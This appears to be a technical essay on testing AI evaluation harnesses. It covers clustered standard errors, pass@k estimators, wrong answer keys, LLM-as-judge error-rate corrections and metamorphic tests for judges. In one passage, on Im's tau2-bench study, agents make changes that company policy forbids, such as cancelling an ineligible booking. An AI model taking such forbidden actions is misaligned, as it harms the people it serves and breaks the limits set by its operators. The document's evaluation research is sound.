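With *m* questions per text, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which statisticians call the design effect. Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 357 independent ones. The ordinary interval doesn't account for this, so it should contain 0.7 only about 76% of the time. If a harness is supposed to allow for shared texts but its intervals also contain 0.7 about 76% of the time, it is probably not using the labels that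 link questions to texts.

The usual remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions on the same text:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)(*yⱼ* − *ȳ*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* are the scores of two different questions on one text, *ȳ* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. In the simulation, this should bring coverage back to just under 95%.

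The clustered standard error formula can also be tested exactly by entering every question twice and labeling each pair of copies as one text. The copies add no information, so the clustered standard error should equal the ordinary standard error from the original run, while the ordinary one falls by a factor of √2. The ten-item run, with its variance divided by *n*, had a standard error of 0.155. After doubling, the ordinary formula gives 0.110 and the clustered formula still gives 0.155.

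The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of texts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and checked whether the 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool:

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
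|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals had almost the same average width in all four rows, so a reader couldn't have told from the harness's report that the bottom row had a problem. The method in the last column, a counterpart of the clustered standard error, improves coverage a lot, but coverage is still too low with ten templates. With 40 coding tasks all from one software project, the same method had a coverage of zero, because the variation between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

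Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other problems in advance and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. Coverage for the ordinary score was then between 93% and 98% on the concentrated draws from GSM-Symbolic.

### pass@k

Many evaluations give a model several attempts at each task. The metric pass@*k* estimates the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* the probability that all *k* succeed. If a model made *m* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the standard estimates are

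pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)  and  pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The harness averages these over the tasks.

Ten attempts with seven successes make a good test case to work out by hand. For *k* = 2, there are 45 pairs of attempts. Three pairs contain two failures and 21 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 42/45 = 0.933 and pass^2 is 21/45 = 0.467.

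A tester could easily write down the wrong expected value here. A model that succeeds 70% of the time has a true pass@2 of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. A simpler but biased formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*m*)^*k*, also gives 0.91 for seven successes out of ten. A tester who expected 0.91 from this one task would reject the correct code and accept the biased formula.

The result reverses over many tasks. If the 0.7 model makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the number of successes varies from task to task. The standard formula then averages 0.91, the correct value, and the biased formula averages 0.889. The 99.9% acceptance range is about 0.900 to 0.920, so the biased formula will nearly always fail the test.

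The tasks should also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is still 0.7, but its true pass@2 is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. A harness that averages the success rates before applying the formula will report 0.91. The version where every task has a probability of 0.7 can't expose this fault, because the order of the two steps makes almost no difference.

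Real tasks do differ this much. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, an agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent's chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

A harness that passes the coverage test for its average score may still report misleading intervals for pass@*k*, so those intervals need their own coverage test. The widened intervals that worked for Qiu's ordinary scores contained the true pass@16 only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests two possible causes, a poor estimate of the correlation and a formula that leaves out parts of the sampling plan, but couldn't fully separate them.

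### False alarms

A statistical test will sometimes fail even when the code is correct. At the 5% level, a suite of 200 such tests produces ten false failures per run on average, and developers will soon learn to ignore it. At the 0.1% level, the average falls to 0.2, but if the tests are independent, about 18% of runs will still contain at least one false failure.

Detecting the fault that loses 2% of right answers takes about 11,400 questions at the 5% level and 22,500 at the 0.1% level, so doubling the number of questions cuts false alarms fifty-fold. When questions are easy to generate, there is little reason to use the 5% level. Tests of coverage also benefit from a stricter level. A correct method's measured coverage falls outside the range from 94% to 96% in about 4% of simulations, so an automated test should accept 93.4% to 96.6%.

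Developers of statistical software face the same problem. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) describes automatic tests for probabilistic programs, which estimate unknown quantities from data. One of the tests generates data from known values and checks that the program recovers them, which is similar to testing a harness with the 0.7 model. Jarma, Dall and colleagues ran 123 tests 200 times each, and only six, all involving complex statistical models, gave different verdicts on different runs. This is encouraging, but 200 runs can't rule out rare failures, since a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has only an 18% chance of failing even once in that many runs.

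With a fixed seed, a test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. But a developer who tries seeds until one passes makes the test much less likely to catch a fault. If a test catches a certain fault 90% of the time, and the developer tries up to ten seeds and accepts any pass, the fault has a 65% chance of getting through. A better rule is to decide in advance on one rerun with a new seed and more questions, and to treat a second failure as a bug.

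*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) separates tests that fail with a constant probability from those whose result depends on something left over from earlier runs. The calculations above apply only to the first kind. If a test usually passes alone but fails after another test, adding more questions won't help. The tester should look for shared state, such as the database that tau-bench's scorer failed to restore.

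### A price path on which no rule makes money

The 0.7 model has a counterpart for testing backtest engines. A simulated share starts at $5,000 and each day rises or falls by $1 with equal probability, regardless of earlier moves. A trading rule can use only past prices, so its expected gain on the next day is ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 per share, whatever its position. The expected profit of every rule with a limited position is therefore zero before costs. With a $1 fee per trade, it is minus $1 times the expected number of trades.

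Suppose a rule owns one share on the day after each rise and none on the day after each fall. Over 1,000 days it owns the share on about 500, so its profit before costs has a standard deviation of √500, or about $22, and the 99.9% acceptance range is −$74 to +$74. An engine that applies every signal one day early, as F-Squared applied its signals one week early, will own the share on every rising day and no falling day, and will report a profit of about $500.

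A rarer error is hard to see in the total here too. If the engine looks ahead on only 2% of days, the expected profit is $10, and the tester would need about 105,000 days to have a 90% chance of catching the error from the total. Comparing the engine's positions with the recorded path should reveal about ten wrong positions in the first 1,000 days.

For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent is a scripted model that guesses at random. With four options it should score 25%, and if it reliably scores more, the scorer is accepting some wrong answers.

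A tester can also use the random path to measure the error from guessing how the price moved within a candle. Suppose a trader buys at $100 with a stop loss at $98 and a target at $102. On a path with equal chances of small rises and falls, the price reaches each level first half the time, so the average profit is zero. Suppose the tester then groups the prices into candles, and 10% of trades end in a candle that contains both levels. An engine that always counts the target as reached first will record a gain on 55% of trades and report an average profit of $0.20 per trade, all of it due to that assumption. About 2,100 trades are enough to detect this error with 90% power at the 0.1% significance level.

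## When there is no exact right answer

Even a random output has a definite score once the model has written it, provided somebody knows the right answer. Tasks can fall short of this in three ways, and each leaves a known-answer test with less to check:

| Situation | Example | What a known-answer test can still assert |
|---|---|---|
| The answer exists, but the key is wrong | The key gives 18 × 7 as 116 | The scorer follows its key |
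| Several answers are acceptable | "Name the capital of South Africa", which has three | The scorer accepts each listed answer, and the total lies between two limits |
| Quality is a matter of judgement | Whether a summary is clear | The scorer agrees with people on particular summaries |

### Wrong answer keys

If the key for 18 × 7 is 116, a scorer without bugs will accept 116 and reject the correct answer, 126. A scorer that follows its key perfectly can therefore still give wrong scores, and the only way to find the error is to redo the multiplication.

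Checking a stored answer is much harder when it comes from research physics. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems of SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code for scientific calculations. It found 263 defects, of which 192 could make a correct solution fail. Only someone with specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics could recognise 150 of those 192. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem because its description didn't determine a unique answer and no method reproduced the stored one.

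The other 64 problems have 287 steps between them, and a model solves a problem only if it passes every step. One bad test can therefore cost it the whole problem. Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on both versions of the benchmark:

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Whole problems solved | 9–27% | 69–92% |

Before the correction, the best models all scored close to 60% on the steps, which looked like a limit on their ability. The correction also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro, from ByteDance, fell from first place to sixth on whole problems, and GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. Most of these results come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

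Many of the corrections added information to the prompt, which may have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs. They also examined four models step by step and traced all 164 newly passed steps to documented corrections. This is fairly convincing, but the same team found the defects, fixed them and reviewed the fixes.

The defects that needed specialist knowledge fall into seven kinds, including these four:

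| Defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The key relies on a convention that the prompt doesn't state | 77 | Two ways to factorise a matrix differ only in sign, and the test accepts one |
| The stored answer is wrong | 33 | A formula for rotations has a sign error |
| The test expects one particular sequence of random numbers | 22 | A simulation of a helium atom |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 | Results must agree to about 15 digits |

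Correct solutions can still pass despite such defects. Only six of the 64 problems were free of defects that could reject correct work, yet Seed 2.1 Pro solved 17 problems in the original version. If a prompt leaves a convention open, a model may happen to choose the one used in the answer key.

A tester can catch some wrong answers without calculating the right one, because the right answer has to obey a rule. A rotation never changes the angle between two lines, so the columns of its matrix must be at right angles. The matrix for a 30° rotation has the columns (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866), which are at right angles. Without the minus sign, the columns aren't at right angles, so the matrix can't be a rotation. The sign error in SciCode broke the same kind of rule in a larger matrix. Obeying the rule doesn't prove that an answer is right, though, since the matrix for a 40° rotation would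 pass too.

Errors in the tests matter most when models have similar scores. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ in score by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

### Several acceptable answers

Each of the 77 missing conventions leaves several answers acceptable. Some matrix factorisations allow a choice of signs, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3). Hu and colleagues stated the convention in the prompt. A scorer could instead accept any valid factorisation by checking that the factors have the required form and multiply to the original matrix.

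Sometimes nobody can settle whether an answer should count as correct. The solution is to report the worst and best possible scores, as with undecidable candles in backtests. If 70 of 100 answers are right on any reading of the question, 18 are wrong on any reading, and 12 depend on the reading, the score is between 70% and 82%.

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, apply this idea to agent runs whose stored records may not show what happened. They check each run against a list of requirements and label it as supported, contradicted or unknown. With *P* supported runs and *U* unknown ones out of *N*, they report the range

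[*P*/*N*, (*P* + *U*)/*N*].

These are their results for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% |
| AgentDojo (useful work under attack) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% |
| tau3-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% |

The AndroidWorld percentages correspond to 13 supported and 41 unknown runs out of 82. AndroidWorld's records often lack the phone's final state, so readers can't tell from them whether the agent did what the score implies.

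tau3-bench has a different problem. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports that Gao and Zhou examined 300 of its retail runs and that only one lacked evidence of the final state. The range therefore runs from 212/300 to 213/300. The reported 77.0% is above the upper limit, so missing evidence can't explain it. In 24 runs, the reward disagreed with the recorded actions.

The code that calculates the range is easy to test. Given six supported runs, one unknown and three contradicted, it should return 0.6 to 0.7. If the tester relabels the unknown run as supported, both limits should be 0.7, and if the tester relabels it as contradicted, both should be 0.6.

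Such a range covers uncertainty about how to score these particular runs. It is not a confidence interval, and an estimate for other tasks would need a wider range to account for the choice of tasks.

Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose two models give identical answers to the 12 debatable questions on a 100-question test, and one has 70 other right answers while the other has 65. Their ranges are 70–82% and 65–77%, but the first model leads by five points under every reading of the debatable questions. Calculating the difference under each reading is therefore better than comparing the two ranges.

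A ranking makes little sense when there are too many unknowns. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which scores online shops on how well AI agents can buy from them, uses the same kind of range and leaves a shop unranked when the tests cover too little.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also uses a separate label for insufficient evidence, in a review of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Because the review covered only recorded failures, it couldn't find scores that were too high.

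### Labelled answers for a judge model

Some requirements can't be checked from a database. In ThinkingBox, an agent benchmark from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The scorer can check whether the booking includes the request, but the agent may also have to tell the guest that the room depends on availability. To check this, ThinkingBox asks a judge model a narrow question about whether the reply says so.

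Narrow questions are easier to test than "Was this a good reply?" because people are more likely to agree on the answer. For both kinds of question, people label a set of replies as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester then compares the labels with the verdicts.

Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on 45 of 50 replies. The 95% Wilson interval for its agreement runs from about 79% to 96%, so the judge may be wrong on anywhere from one reply in 25 to one in five. With 450 out of 500, the interval would be 87% to 92%.

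The 90% agreement can also be misleading. If 45 of the 50 replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 45 times. The tester should therefore report both sensitivity, the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

### Correcting for known error rates

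If both rates are known, they can correct the judge's pass rate. Let *θ* be the true share of good answers, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and passes 60% of the answers. Then *θ* = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. As a check, if 571 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 514 of them and 86 of the 429 bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

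*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease when the screening test is imperfect.

In practice, the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

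[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. With 1,000 scored answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the example becomes 0.57 ± 0.08. The interval for the uncorrected pass rate, 0.60 ± 0.03, looks much more precise, but it is an interval for the wrong quantity.

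People had to label 200 answers for this. Labelling 200 random answers from the model under test, without using the judge, would have given 0.57 ± 0.07, which is slightly better. Lee and colleagues found that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers is worth using only if it is right more than about 85% of the time, even if its verdicts cost nothing. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

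The correction code can have exact known-answer tests, because a tester can script the verdicts. With the rates above, 600 passes in 1,000 should give 0.571. The tests should also include an observed pass rate of 0.15, because the formula gives a negative result, −0.07. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, sets negative results to zero.

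The formula can also fail without giving an impossible result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for problems in customers' conversations and found none in one batch. If the judge never raises false alarms, the corrected rate is zero divided by its sensitivity, which is zero whether it catches 90% of problems or 20%. Someone has to read the conversations to find out what the judge missed.

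### When the error rates change

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves expensive labelling, but it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

Suppose a second model also gives good answers 57% of the time, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge fails only 60% of them instead of 80%. The judge then passes 68.6% of its answers. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.686 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or about 0.69. The two models are equally good, but the second appears 9 points better before the correction and 12 points after it.

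The correction made the error larger because, with shared error rates, it divides the difference between two models by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which statisticians call *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. For any judge better than that, *J* is positive, so dividing by it can't change which model is ahead, even when the ranking is wrong. The correction may still improve the estimate of each model's level.

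Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Fiedler had two judges score answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, whose answer key provides the true accuracy. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The estimates of its lead, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
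| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With either judge, the 95% intervals in the first two rows exclude zero, so the evaluator would have been wrongly confident that Qwen was better. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, because it passed many of Gemma's wrong answers. Using separate rates avoided this mistake, but the intervals were more than 90 points wide.

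PPI++ starts with the share of good answers among a model's labelled answers, then adjusts that share using the difference between the judge's scores on the labelled and unlabelled answers. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the judge's scores little weight. It was the only method to put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead.

The error rates didn't carry over between subjects either. On maths, Mistral Large's *J* was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them, especially when the models are close.

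Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion when those values are poor instead of switching to whichever method gives the most favorable result.

### How far evaluators disagree

On tau2-bench, evaluators can compare the database check with a judge that reads the conversation. In November 2026, Im published results for 2,160 conversations on its airline and retail tasks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scorer only 56.2% of the time. Of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's scorer failed, the judge passed 929.

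To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scores. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

Im also tried a very simple rule that needs no AI model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The table shows how some of the methods compared with the labels:

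| Method | Agreement on handling the request | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scorer | 82% | 40 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 51 | 40 |

The GPT-4.1-mini judge agreed with the labels on 58% of conversations, and its versions caught only six to nine of the 53 wrong decisions. Giving it the policy document hardly helped. Giving the document to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, made it mark nearly every conversation as a fail.

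Im emphasises 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The simple rule caught all 11, while GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 or 11 and Sol without the policy passed six. But Im included a conversation only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule missed more than half of them. In most of those it missed, the agent got a necessary change wrong.

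No correction could make the GPT-4.1-mini judge's scores reliable. Im's figures imply that the judge passed about 97% of the conversations that the agent handled correctly and 92% of those it handled incorrectly. That gives a *J* of about 0.04, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected score by more than 20 points.

### Checking relations between verdicts

Even when nobody knows the right verdict, a tester can check whether verdicts on related inputs are consistent with each other. This is called metamorphic testing, and relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question was one example. The standard test for a judge that compares two answers is to swap their order and check that it still prefers the same answer.

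Suppose A is the better answer and B is longer:

| Judge | Picks from A, B | Picks from B, A | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | A | A | Passes |
| Always picks the first answer | A | B | Fails |
| Always picks the longer answer | B | B | Passes |
| Always picks the worse answer | B | B | Passes |

The swap test catches a judge whose choice depends on the order of the answers, a common fault worth testing for. It would also soon catch a judge that picks at random, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing on ten pairs. But any judge that scores each answer separately and picks the higher score will pass, apart from ties, even if its scores consistently favor the worse answer.

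Asking a judge for the same verdict twice is another metamorphic test, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Im's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly while passing most of the conversations it should have failed.

A stronger test adds a false sentence to a good answer and checks that the judge doesn't prefer the new version. This catches judges that pick the longer answer as well as judges that pick the worse one. The tester knows which version is better, so the test has a known answer and checks more than consistency, although that answer is a ranking rather than a score.

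### Two views of labelled answers

Some evaluators would count labelled answers as known answers in a weaker sense, because the expected verdicts come from outside the judge. The International Network makes a similar recommendation, that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Lee and colleagues go further and treat the human verdict as the truth, assuming that people agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements.

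Im's study strongly supports the opposing view, that labels only measure agreement with particular people and verify nothing. The two labellers agreed in 65% of conversations about whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after they met to settle the criteria. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because both labelled most conversations as compliant. A rule that calls every conversation compliant matched the final labels about 69% of the time, more often than the benchmark's scorer, the simple rule or the GPT-4.1-mini judge (with or without the policy). A judge that disagreed with these labels might have been wrong or might have interpreted the policy differently.

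Each view is right about some labels. To tell which, it helps to ask Mughal and Bilal's question: what would a tester point to in defending the verdict? If a policy forbids cancelling a certain type of ticket and the agent cancels one, the tester can point to the policy and the database, which anyone can check. The label is then a known answer in the full sense, and a judge that passes the conversation is wrong. If the only defence is that two people thought a summary was clear, the label records an opinion. That opinion may be exactly what the evaluator wants to predict, but matching it doesn't show that the judge is correct.

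Clear cases and ordinary outputs should go into separate sets, because adding clear cases to a sample of ordinary outputs would make the judge look more accurate than it is on those outputs. Each clear case should have a written reason for its verdict, and a single failure should prompt an investigation. The other set should be a random sample of real outputs, which the tester uses to estimate the judge's error rates. At least two people should label each output in this sample, so that readers can compare how often the judge disagrees with people with how often people disagree with each other.
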